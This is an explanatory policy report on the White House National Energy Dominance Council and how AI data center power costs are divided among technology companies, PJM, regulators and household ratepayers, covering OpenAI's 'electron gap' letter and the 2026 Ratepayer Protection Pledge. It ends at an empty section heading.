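# The US National Energy Dominance Council and the technology companies seeking power for AI

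## What the council is, and how data center power costs reach other customers

The National Energy Dominance Council is a White House body that coordinates federal energy policy. President Donald Trump created it in February 2025. During its first two years, technology companies rushed to find electricity for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence. Data centers used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, according to *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has estimated that the share could reach 12 percent in 2028.

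The technology companies are OpenAI, which in October 2025 asked for 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, and the hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centers and include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They have dealt with the council and the US Department of Energy (DOE) over how to get that power. New plants and power lines are expensive, and either the companies or other ratepayers must pay for them. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility bill, but the concern is mostly about households and small businesses. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that protecting those customers has been a focus of legislation in the current Congress.

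### An advisory body

*Establishing the National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), the founding order published in the Federal Register, makes the Interior Secretary chair of the council and the Energy Secretary vice-chair. Seventeen other officials have seats by title, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Commerce, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, and the president's economic and national security advisers. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy is also a member. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, is not listed, though the president may add the heads of other agencies.

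The council's job under the order is to advise. It proposes a national energy strategy, recommends ways to speed up permits, and helps the government and private energy companies work together. Within its first 100 days, it also had to advise on raising electricity capacity quickly, reopening closed power plants, and ending practices that make energy more expensive. Agencies must assist it on request, but only as far as the law permits, and they keep their existing powers. The council therefore cannot set electricity rates, approve a power line, or order a utility to connect a customer.

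The council has access to federal officials and the president. *Inside the White House's National Energy Dominance Council* (Cai and Lefebvre, 2025) describes it as modeled on the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, with the aim of getting individual projects moving. At a February 2026 anniversary event, Blake Deeley, one of its deputy directors, called it a "one-stop shop" for energy companies (transcript in FDD, *The State of American Energy Dominance*, 2026). When a company comes to the council with a stuck permit, staff find the right official and press for an answer. Staff also draft policy for the president to sign, and a colleague of Deeley's said at the same event that they had prepared four executive orders on nuclear power in six weeks. The council can also negotiate agreements. In January 2026, it and 13 governors agreed on a non-binding Statement of Principles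 for the largest US grid, which the Interior Department (2026) announced as a "landmark agreement."

Unlike the council, DOE has its own legal powers. It has used emergency authority under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep aging coal plants from closing. Klass and Owen (2026) argue in *The President and the Power Grid* that Congress meant that authority for wartime and sudden emergencies, and that using it this way has expanded the president's role in running the grid and reduced FERC's. If they are right, the council's advice matters more than its formal powers suggest, because the president it advises now has more say over the grid.

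That advice is hard for outsiders to judge. *Trump's Energy Council Is a Massive Sham* (Elder, 2026) accuses the council of operating in secrecy. The article is a polemic, and council staff do speak at public events, but the order doesn't require them to publish their recommendations.

### The people, and the energy they favor

The council's chair, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, was a senior vice president at Microsoft before serving two terms as governor of North Dakota. The vice-chair, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, ran the oilfield services company Liberty Energy. Jarrod Agen, the executive director, previously worked in communications at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. These details come from *One Year In*, a guide to the council's staff by the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group.

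Peter Lake, the council's senior director for power, was the member of staff closest to the data center question. He had chaired the Texas utility commission after the deadly winter storm of 2021. Siegel and Tamborrino (2026) reported in *Power grid guru Peter Lake to leave Trump's Energy Dominance Council* that he helped drive the White House proposals for connecting data centers quickly while protecting ratepayers. He left at the end of July 2026. By mid-September, Nick Elliot, who had run DOE's Grid Deployment Office, held the title, according to the event page for CSIS's *Powering America*.

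In July 2025, Lake told state utility regulators in Boston that the administration was "100% focused" on supplying enough electricity to win an "AI arms race" and that the country was falling behind on power (S&P Global, 2025). He complained that connecting a data center in some places took longer than the eight years and two months it took to put a man on the moon. He wanted grid operators to get more out of existing wires, delay power plant retirements and shorten the queue for connections.

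Agen gave a fuller plan that September in CSIS's *The National Energy Dominance Council* (2025), an interview at a Washington think tank. He called the council "a start up within the White House" and described three phases for the grid: stabilizing it by keeping coal plants open, then optimizing it with better equipment and lines, and finally growing it, chiefly by building nuclear plants and data centers together. He said the power for AI should not come at the ratepayer's expense, but he did not explain how to arrange that. Neither the interview nor Lake's Boston remarks contain a rule for dividing the costs.

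Both men were much clearer about which plants they wanted. The order's list of national energy assets includes crude oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind or solar. "The president has not focused on wind and solar," Agen said in June 2025, as Behr (2025) reported in *AI's energy demand ratchets up pressure on Republicans*. That same day, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business was asking the Senate to keep clean energy tax credits available for longer. By February 2026, the council was helping individual projects get built, but not wind or solar ones, according to Stevenson and Anchondo (2026) in *Trump's 'energy dominance' council in search of projects to champion*.

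Agen said the objection was to subsidies, and that a source that cannot survive without tax credits should not survive. When a reporter pointed out that nuclear power also relies on tax credits, Agen answered that nuclear is new, has lacked investment and will be reliable. Lake's objection was better. He said at the anniversary event that Texas has about 75,000 megawatts of wind and solar, but that every month or so the weather still leaves the state dependent on gas, coal and nuclear plants, so "you have to pay twice".

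Lake is right that a grid needs plants it can call on in the worst hours of the year, such as a still winter night. In the other hours, a wind farm saves fuel and holds down the price of energy. Behr reported that the turbine maker GE Vernova's order book for 2028 was filling up, with other orders running to 2029 and 2030, and that new nuclear plants were even further off. For the next few years, declining to help wind and solar therefore probably means less new supply just as the data centers arrive, and scarce supply is why the first of the two cost routes below is so expensive.

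### Who decides what

Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Energy is what it delivers over time, which household meters measure in kilowatt-hours. A plant's capacity factor is the energy it produces as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full capacity, so a 100 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 percent produces as much energy in a year as a 25 MW plant that always runs at full output. Engineers have to size a grid for its peak, the few hours when demand is highest. A large load is a single very large user, such as a data center, though the size threshold varies by rule.

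The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission on high-voltage lines and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the states regulate nearly everything else, including sales to end users and local distribution lines. State utility commissions approve retail rates and the utilities' investments. According to another firm, Pillsbury, they have long treated even steel mills and refineries as retail customers, and they treated data centers the same way.

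PJM, the company that operates the largest US grid, sits between the two levels. Its grid covers 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM runs its own power markets under a tariff, a rulebook of terms and prices that FERC can reject. In December 2025, FERC found the tariff unjust and unreasonable because it did not properly define service for data centers located at power plants. JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* describes how that ruling came close to the line between wholesale and retail.

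As a result, no single regulator sees a data center's whole effect on a household bill. Mark Christie, then FERC's chairman, told regulators at the Boston meeting where Lake also spoke that the two most important questions in their field were "who pays and who profits". The answers depend on which of the two routes the costs take.

### The first route: the capacity auction

PJM pays power plants to be available. It forecasts the peak demand of a future year, adds a margin, and holds an auction in which plant owners offer capacity. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted plant in the same area receives that price, including plants that would have taken far less.

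Suppose, using invented round numbers, that existing customers need 100,000 MW and the auction clears at $50 per megawatt per day, so they pay $5 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 MW of demand. Few new plants can be ready in time, so PJM has to accept higher offers and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day. Existing customers now pay $15 million a day for the same 100,000 MW, three times as much as before.

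The data centers here pay the same price per megawatt as a household does. The extra $10 million goes to the owners of power plants, most of which already existed. Those owners are one answer to Christie's question about who profits.

PJM bills the charges to load-serving entities, the utilities and suppliers that buy power for end customers. They pass the charges on most directly in states where utilities no longer own the plants. In the Chicago area, for example, the standard supply rate rose by 3 cents to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour on June 1, 2025, adding roughly $100 to $200 a year to most households' bills, according to RAP, a group that advises regulators. A speaker at a Brookings (2026) event said that data centers' effect on capacity prices first reached bills on that date. The speaker also said that capacity made up about a quarter of PJM's wholesale costs and that auctions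 had already set capacity prices through May 2028.

PJM's independent market monitor calls data center growth "the primary reason" for the tight market and high prices, in a report quoted in Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?* Fortune (2026) reports that the monitor puts the resulting price increases at $23 billion. The environmental group NRDC objects that because the auction relies on forecasts, customers can pay for data centers that never get built (E&E News, *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers*). More demand also raises the hourly price of energy, and NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* suggests that this has had a bigger impact in PJM than capacity prices have.

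### The second route: the wires

A large data center may need its own substation and new high-voltage lines. The utility builds them and adds the cost to its transmission rates, which FERC oversees. Those rates spread the cost over everyone the utility's grid serves, usually in proportion to how much power they use when demand peaks. The state commission then divides the utility's share among classes of customers, such as households and industry, and households pay their portion through their electric bills.

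Regulators in principle follow "cost causation," the rule that whoever causes a cost should pay it, but the cost of one customer's substation can go unnoticed in a general charge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined connection projects in PJM and found that only 5 percent required the data center to pay its own connection costs, according to Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*. Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025) describes a less visible way that costs reach other customers, the special contract. A utility and a data center agree on a confidential price, and if it is too low, other customers make up the shortfall without seeing the terms.

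A 2024 analysis by Virginia officials, however, concluded that data centers there paid the full cost of their service, The Spokesman-Review reported, though the officials warned that many more large users could raise everyone's rates. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a sponsored paper from an energy consultancy, likewise found no systematic cost shifting so far but a remaining risk of it. These findings don't necessarily contradict the monitor's, because a cost-of-service study checks whether a class of customers pays its allotted share. In the auction example above, the data centers would pass that test even though the household bill went up.

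Burgum cites North Dakota as a counterexample, saying that demand there grew 38 percent in a decade and that prices are the lowest in the country. New customers can lower bills because they help pay for the existing grid. But the data center project he described used "stranded" power, which had no other way to reach the market. PJM is short of capacity, so the example does not apply there.

### What the three main remedies change

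Self-supply means that a company builds, contracts for or buys new generation to cover its own data centers. It acts on the first route, because if 5,000 MW of new plants arrive along with 5,000 MW of new demand, the auction price need not move much. Joseph Bowring, PJM's market monitor, favors requiring it. Self-supply works only if the plants are new and on time, since a contract with an existing plant takes its output away from someone else. The plants must also be able to run when demand peaks, which solar panels cannot do on a January evening. Burgum has suggested that a company needing 1 GW should build 1.2 GW and give the grid the surplus. Even then, other customers share the cost of the wires unless the company pays for them separately, which is why the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 covers both generation and delivery, according to the White House's fact sheet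 (2026).

Burgum's alternative for companies that do not build is curtailment. A curtailable data center is able and obliged to cut its draw from the grid when power is scarce. It may be able to keep computing, because many sites have backup generators; Lake put the national total at up to 35,000 MW. If PJM can count on the cut, it can buy less capacity, and the auction price falls for everyone. The data center still pushes up energy prices during the rest of the year, and it still needs wires big enough for its full draw. Curtailment can even increase the transmission costs that other customers pay. Where a customer's share of those costs depends on its use in a few peak hours, a data center that cuts back in those hours pays less for lines already built, and others pay the difference. Harvard ELI warned of this in 2025.

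The third remedy is a separate data center tariff, a set of rates and conditions that a state commission approves for large power users only. The common version requires a deposit and minimum payments for 10 to 15 years. This protects other customers if a data center closes early or never uses the power it asked for, but does little to shield them from other costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that such reforms "do not change who pays for the new costs," because everyone's rates still include the new plants and transmission lines.

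Some stricter tariffs require the customer to bring its own generation and pay for grid upgrades, as Alex Fitzsimmons, a senior DOE official, described in an interview with Lutz (2026), *DOE's Alex Fitzsimmons on energy markets, AI, renewables and more*. But state tariffs govern retail rates, while FERC regulates the auction and transmission rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore wants FERC to charge a line built for one customer to that customer, and state commissions to pass the charge through to the data center's own bill.

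## 2025: the companies' requests and OpenAI's letter on the "electron gap"

In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in 10 GW of US data centers. By October, its sites in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and Wisconsin totaled nearly 7 GW, according to OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025). Projects of this size need land and power plants, and the government could help with both. Burgum, the council's chair, had already said in May 2025 that the US was ahead in technology but that "China is winning on electricity," The Washington Times (2025) reported.

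DOE owns large sites left over from the nuclear weapons program. In April 2025 it identified 16 that could hold data centers, and later that year it invited developers to four of them. For Paducah, Kentucky, it chose Brookfield and NextEra to build a 1.8 GW campus with 2 GW of gas plants, due for completion in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). In July 2026, DOE's nuclear weapons agency announced that DOE had picked a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River, South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, DOE is not accepting the proposals it requested, according to Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. The Idaho National Laboratory took applications until November 2025, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.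 The largest project is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which is not one of the four sites, and OpenAI will be its tenant.

DOE also closed a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy in November 2025 to help restart the Crane nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. Microsoft has agreed to buy Crane's output. Because the plant was closed, its power will add to the grid's supply, as self-supply requires. But the company and ratepayers are no longer the only ones who may pay, because taxpayers lose the money if Constellation cannot repay the loan. DOE has made a similar loan of $1.52 billion for the Palisades reactor in Michigan, and in February 2026 it lent $26.5 billion to two southern utilities, Georgia Power and Alabama Power.

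### The letter

OpenAI wanted much more public money than this. On October 27, 2025, it sent an 11-page letter to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios sits on the council, but OpenAI did not address the letter to the council. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the US only 51 GW. Lehane called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. Lehane argued that this would be enough to power AI, replace retiring plants and meet ordinary growth, and that it would make energy cheaper.

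The requests come in four groups. The first, on industry, contains most of the money:

- **A tax credit.** Congress created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit for chip factories. Lehane wanted it to cover chip suppliers, grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centers too.
- **Grants, loans and loan guarantees.** These would go to US manufacturers in markets that China distorts, such as copper, aluminum and electrical steel.
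- **Financing for transmission lines.** Lehane named existing loan and grant programs at DOE and the Department of Agriculture.
- **A reserve of raw materials.** The government would stockpile copper, aluminum, rare earths and semiconductor materials, as it does oil.

In the second group, on permits and connections, Lehane asked for firmer deadlines for connecting new power plants, faster air and water permits, and quicker connections for large loads that can reduce their demand. He welcomed DOE's proposal from the previous week on connecting large loads. The proposals in the third group would fund training for electricians and other trades. OpenAI expected its own projects to need about 20 percent of the existing workforce in those trades over five years. The fourth group, on national security, has little to do with electricity.

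The tax credit is probably the most valuable item. It is worth 35 percent of an investment, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to OpenAI (Warren, 2026). Lehane put Stargate's planned investment at over $400 billion in three years. If all of that qualified, the credit would come to about $140 billion, shared among the owners of the buildings and equipment. Some of the spending would surely not qualify, but even a quarter of that credit would be 35 times the Crane loan.

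In return, OpenAI offered to bring its own power. Lehane said the company was building gas and solar projects "behind the meter," meaning on the data center's side of the utility's meter, and was trying to connect them to the grid so that neighbors could use the surplus. He said it was also adding capacity to the grid in Wisconsin, and that its data centers were "designed to be curtailable," meaning that their power use could be reduced. A month earlier, OpenAI had said in its policy blueprint *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) that it was designing systems that could take AI training runs offline at short notice.

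These offers are useful but loosely defined. Lehane gave no total for the new generation and did not promise to pay for substations or power lines. In the letter, OpenAI asked FERC to improve "cost-sharing" on lines between regions but did not say what share data centers should bear. A data center designed to curtail its power use has no obligation to do it, so a grid operator could not count on the cut. OpenAI made a broader promise to pay in March 2026, when it signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

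### The arithmetic of the gap

China added 429 GW in 2024, about eight times as much as the US. The 100 GW target is ambitious, at about twice what the US added that year and 8 percent of total US generating capacity, which OpenAI put at 1,251 GW. Even if the US met the target, it would still add less than a quarter of what China added in 2024.

One of the letter's numbers is wrong. Lehane wrote that China accounted for "more than half of all global electricity growth" and that the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%." If 51 GW were 12 percent of world growth, the world would have added 425 GW, less than China added alone.

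In the blueprint's footnotes, OpenAI cited the International Energy Agency (IEA) for both shares. The cited IEA page, *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, attributes more than half of global growth in 2024 to China, but this is growth in electricity use, not capacity. The page has no 12 percent figure for the US. OpenAI's web summary of the letter describes 51 GW as "roughly one-eighth of China's increase," and 51 divided by 429 is 12 percent. OpenAI seems to have taken the US addition as a share of China's, presented it as a share of the world's, and set it beside a figure for growth in electricity use.

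This is careless, but it does not undermine the eight-to-one ratio, because growth in electricity consumption gives about the same ratio. China used 9,852 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2024, according to Enerdata's *China installs record capacity for solar (+45%) and wind (+18%) in 2024*. The IEA put growth at 7 percent in China and 2 percent in the US, which uses roughly 4,000 TWh a year. Consumption therefore grew by about 640 TWh in China and 80 TWh in the US.

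A more serious objection is that China mostly built solar and wind, which have low capacity factors. They made up 83 percent of the 429 GW, according to Climate Energy Finance's *Monthly China Energy Update December 2024* (2025). Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reported that they were 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but supplied only 22 percent of the year's output. A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of everything else.

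But the US also builds mostly solar, along with batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The table below compares what the two countries built in 2025, the latest full year. The Chinese capacity figures come from Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). Most of the US capacity figures come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), a report by the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The US wind and gas figures come from North American Clean Energy. The output columns are estimates that assume capacity factors of 13 percent for solar in China and 24 percent in the US, 24 percent for wind in China and 34 percent in the US, 50 percent for coal and gas in both countries, and 40 percent for the rest.

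| Added in 2025 | China, GW | China, TWh a year | US, GW | US, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 360 | 27 | 55 |
| Wind | 119 | 250 | 6 | 20 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | 405 | 6 | 25 |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 16 | 55 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Batteries | not counted | none | 15 | none |
| Total | 543 | 1,070 | 53 | 100 |

(The US capacity column adds up to slightly more than its total because the sources differ and the figures are rounded.)

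The gap in capacity grew to about ten to one in 2025, and the gap in output was about the same. The estimate for coal and gas is the least certain, because a new coal plant may run in place of an old one. Excluding coal and gas for both countries, the ratio is still about nine to one. The comparison also makes the US look better because the American total includes batteries and the Chinese total doesn't. The five kinds of plant in Climate Energy Finance's breakdown account for all 429 GW of the Chinese total. Without batteries, the US added about 38 GW in 2025, and China added 14 times as much.

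The gap is real, but the 100 GW target is harder to defend because Lehane did not say what kind of capacity it should be. Latitude Media, an energy news site, expected mostly renewables, with some gas, because renewables are among the fastest sources to build and gas turbines have a growing backlog. The EIA's figures are consistent with that. Developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026, close to OpenAI's target, but 65 percent of it was wind and solar, which the council does not help, and another 28 percent was batteries. Under the table's assumptions, those 86 GW would produce about 155 TWh a year, enough to run less than 18 GW of data centers around the clock.

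The mix of power sources also matters to ratepayers, because the US could meet OpenAI's target entirely with solar panels and still do very little to lower PJM's capacity price.

### Whether power is what limits American AI

Lehane argued that a shortage of electricity threatens the US lead in AI. The letter's best evidence is about delays. Critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive, and one Midwestern transmission line, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, took 13 years to complete. Demand is also growing fast. DOE cites an updated Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by the end of the decade, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

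One objection to the "electron gap" argument is that little of China's new electricity goes to data centers. The IEA estimates that they accounted for only about 3 percent of the growth in Chinese demand from 2022 to 2024. Industry accounted for almost half, and a large part of that came from factories making solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles. Chinese data centers used a little over 100 TWh in 2024. American data centers used more, about 175 TWh in 2023 based on their 4.4 percent share of total US consumption, even though the United States was adding far less power than China.

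American supply is also responding. The 53 GW of capacity added in 2025 was the most in any year since 2002, according to the EIA. Another 86 GW is planned for 2026.

Both cases can be partly right, because a data center needs power at a particular place by a particular date, and it's hard to tell from a national total whether that will happen. Lehane's examples show that American projects wait too long for equipment and connections, but not that China's lead in building power plants gives it a lead in AI. For that, one would want an estimate of how much computing the US would lose by adding 50 GW a year instead of 100, which the letter doesn't include. Lehane also represents a company that would benefit from the subsidies. If the main problem is delay at particular sites, the requests on permits and connections are much easier to justify than the tax credit.

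### The argument over a "backstop"

On November 5, nine days after OpenAI's letter, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of data center chips. Asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered, "Exactly," according to Warren's letter to OpenAI.

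Friar retracted the remark that night, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to The Blaze. The next morning David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI," and that if one of the leading companies failed, others would take its place. The Edge Singapore reported that unnamed officials also said the administration had no plans to consider a bailout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," as quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025).

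Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not satisfied and wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked them to say by December 1 what loan guarantees, tax credits or other subsidies they planned to give AI companies, and whether officials had met the companies to discuss a backstop. In the January 2026 letter to Altman, she wrote that Sacks had still not replied and asked whether OpenAI stood by everything in its October letter.

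Warren overstated one point in the November letter. She described OpenAI as seeking loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing critical supplies, to prop up its investments in data centers. Lehane had asked for that money to go to manufacturers of materials and grid equipment. OpenAI would gain from cheaper transformers, but it would not be the borrower.

On the main issue, however, Warren was right that Altman's denial leaves a lot out. It rules out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers, but not a tax credit for data centers generally. The denial is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's September blueprint, which supported expanding federal loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips, and listed lower financing costs for those companies among the benefits. That is close to what Friar said in November.

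Sacks ruled out only a bailout, meaning a rescue after a company fails. The government was still willing to carry some of the risk of building power plants, and DOE finalized the Crane loan that same month. Burgum had gone further in the spring, saying that the council was working on "sovereign risk insurance," according to The Washington Times. The plan would require the government to repay investors if a future administration canceled a fossil fuel or mining project.

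### The power plants in Ohio

OpenAI's offer to bring its own power faces its largest test at the Portsmouth site. SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans to build 10 GW of generation there, including 9.2 GW of gas. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, and the Department of Energy promised that the project would come "at no cost to American families" (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*). In August 2026, OpenAI announced a 10-year lease on a data center with 8 GW of computing (Axios, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, 2026). The first capacity is due in 2028.

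The 10 GW of generation would probably leave no surplus for the grid, because the 8 GW counts only the computers. DOE describes the whole data center development, which also needs cooling, as 10 GW. Burgum's suggestion of 1.2 GW of generation for every gigawatt of demand would require 12 GW. Paducah comes closer to that ratio, with 2 GW of gas for a 1.8 GW campus, and it will also have up to 2.6 GW of batteries.

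The other risk is that the gas plants won't be ready in time. The capacity planned for this site exceeds the 6.3 GW of gas capacity that, according to the EIA, developers expected to add nationwide in 2026. Southern Ohio is part of PJM's grid, so if the computers start running before the turbines do, other customers will pay more through PJM's capacity auction. SB Energy appears to be starting small, since early filings show a first phase of 800 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure*.

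The backstop has come from a private company, Nvidia, which will supply all the chips and has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion. Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Axios describes it as a conditional guarantee of lease and power payments to SB Energy, while Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, reports that it covers the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent. The difference matters to other electricity customers. If OpenAI left early and nobody covered its power payments, they could have to pay for any part of the plants and lines that the utility had added to its rates.

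Local taxpayers would contribute too. A draft agreement published by Pike County (2026) in November would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the county, its schools and other local bodies would receive $1.5 billion if all 17 planned buildings are built, and less if fewer are. The exemption would not apply to the power plants. The county was still asking residents for comments before signing.

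## January to March 2026: the White House asks technology companies to pay

By the start of 2026, electric bills had become a political problem for the president. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* that anger over power prices had helped Democrats win elections in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey. In early January, Trump announced that he was working with technology companies so that Americans would not "pick up the tab" for data centers, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. The council took the problem to PJM, and the White House then went to the companies.

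### The Statement of Principles

Burgum and Wright signed the Statement of Principles for the council on January 15, along with the governors of all 13 PJM states. It is mostly a list of requests to PJM, summarized in the law firm Latham & Watkins's *US Data Center Demand* (2026). The main request was that PJM begin a backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of capacity from new plants, by September 2026. (This is unrelated to the federal backstop that OpenAI's finance chief had suggested in November.) PJM's rules already allowed something similar, but only after three capacity auctions in a row had fallen short. The December 2025 auction was the first to fall short. It missed its target by 6,600 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

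The new plants would get a guaranteed price for 15 years. An ordinary capacity auction sets the price for only one year, which makes it harder to borrow money to build a plant that will run for decades. But under a 15-year contract, someone has to keep paying even if the data centers close or never open. The council and the governors wanted PJM to charge the load-serving entities (the companies that supply electricity to customers) whose new data centers had neither arranged their own power supply nor agreed to have their power cut when the grid runs short. Any remaining cost would go to suppliers that had not secured enough capacity for their customers.

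PJM cannot go further than that, because state law governs how a load-serving entity divides its costs among its own customers. A utility charged for one data center's capacity could spread that cost over every household it serves. In the signed text from the National Energy Dominance Council (2026), the governors therefore agree to "use all available authorities" to ensure that state commissions design rates that pass the backstop costs on to data centers. Each state would have to act separately. The statement is also not binding, as the National Governors Association acknowledges in *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability*. Washington, D.C., is also on PJM's grid, but its mayor did not take part, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize 'Glaring' Omission in White House Plan*.

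The request most likely to help households soon was to extend PJM's price cap. PJM had capped prices in its last two capacity auctions, which the market monitor estimates saved $13.1 billion, Utility Dive reported. The council and the governors wanted to keep the cap for two more auctions, covering the years to mid-2030. Without it, the maximum price would rise from about $325 per megawatt per day to $550. For every 100,000 MW that customers need, the difference could cost them about $8 billion a year. PJM's board worried that a cap could discourage investors from building new plants. The 15-year contracts avoid this problem by paying new plants more without raising what existing plants earn.

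Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, doubted that the plan could work. Officials had described an auction in which technology companies would bid, but St. John reported in *Trump's plan to make data centers pay for power plants* that data centers are retail customers and can't take part in a wholesale auction. The signed text mostly avoids this problem because PJM would bill the load-serving entities, but it doesn't resolve the shortage of gas turbines. St. John noted that almost all the gas plants PJM had fast-tracked the year before would not open until 2030 or later.

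The White House did not invite PJM to the announcement on January 16. Neither the White House nor the governors can give PJM orders, and FERC has to approve changes to its tariff. Analysts at Capstone called the statement "policy signaling, not an imminent market reform," Utility Dive reported. But PJM's board published its own plan the same day, after months of work, and agreed with much of what the council wanted. The board told PJM's staff to carry out a backstop procurement and to consider charging the load-serving entities whose growing demand had left them short of capacity. On February 27, PJM asked FERC to extend the price cap.

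### The $15 billion claim

In its press release on the agreement, the Interior Department went well beyond the signed text. It announced more than $15 billion of new power plants and said that "a coalition of leading technology companies has committed to funding this new generation capacity." The release names no companies, and the signed statement has signature lines for the two secretaries and the governors but none for a company.

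The Department of Energy described the same agreement quite differently. Its *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026) says the secretaries and governors are "urging" PJM to change its rules so that the plants can go ahead. Its *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) adds that data centers should pay "whether they show up and use the power or not," but PJM would have to require this too. An unnamed White House official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by TribLive, that the contracts would support some $15 billion of plants if PJM agreed to the plan. That figure was an estimate of what an auction might pay for, and there is no public evidence that any company had committed to it.

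The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group that represents Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, welcomed the chance "to craft solutions to lower electricity bills" and said the industry was committed to "making investments to modernize the grid," according to WFTV's *How the White House and governors want to fix AI-driven power shortages* (2026). These remarks did not commit the companies to buying power plants.

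The companies may well have been willing to pay. Ma and Tang (2026), in *Trump says he'll make tech firms pay for power. They'd love to*, reported that data center developers wanted long contracts at a predictable price. A Google spokesperson told them that data centers paying their own way was "table stakes." But no company could know in January what the contracts would cost or how PJM would divide them. The $15 billion was also fairly small. It would buy about 4 GW at the price of the gas plants planned for OpenAI's Ohio site, about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. That is less than the shortfall in PJM's December auction.

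### From a draft compact to the signing

Microsoft moved first, promising on January 13 to pay more for its data centers' electricity, hours after Trump urged technology companies to "pay their own way," as Plautz (2026) reported in *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*. By February 10 the White House had drafted a voluntary compact for the whole industry, which Cai, Plautz and Bikales (2026) described in *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes*. Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union speech on February 24, according to Perkins Coie. On March 4, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House.

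The final text is looser than the draft in several places:

| Subject | Draft compact, February | Pledge, March |
|---|---|---|
| New generation | Companies pay 100 percent of the cost | Companies pay the full cost, from "new or otherwise additive" plants |
| Power lines | Full cost of current or future transmission upgrades needed for connection | All new upgrades "required to service" the data centers, with "adequate" network costs |
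| Rented data centers | Same duties as for owned ones | No mention |
| Curtailment | Voluntary, for new data centers | No mention, but backup generators "whenever possible" |
| Water | No harm to local supplies | No mention |
| Federal government | Support for faster grid connections | No promise |

A White House official told Cai and colleagues that the draft was already out of date, so the companies may not have negotiated these terms out. The most important change for OpenAI is that the pledge does not mention rented buildings, because OpenAI will be a tenant at its 8 GW site in Ohio. The environmental law group Earthjustice found it unclear whether the pledge covers the subsidiaries and special-purpose companies that often sign contracts with utilities, according to Argus Media's *Big Tech to sign pledge to pay for AI buildout* (2026).

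### The five commitments

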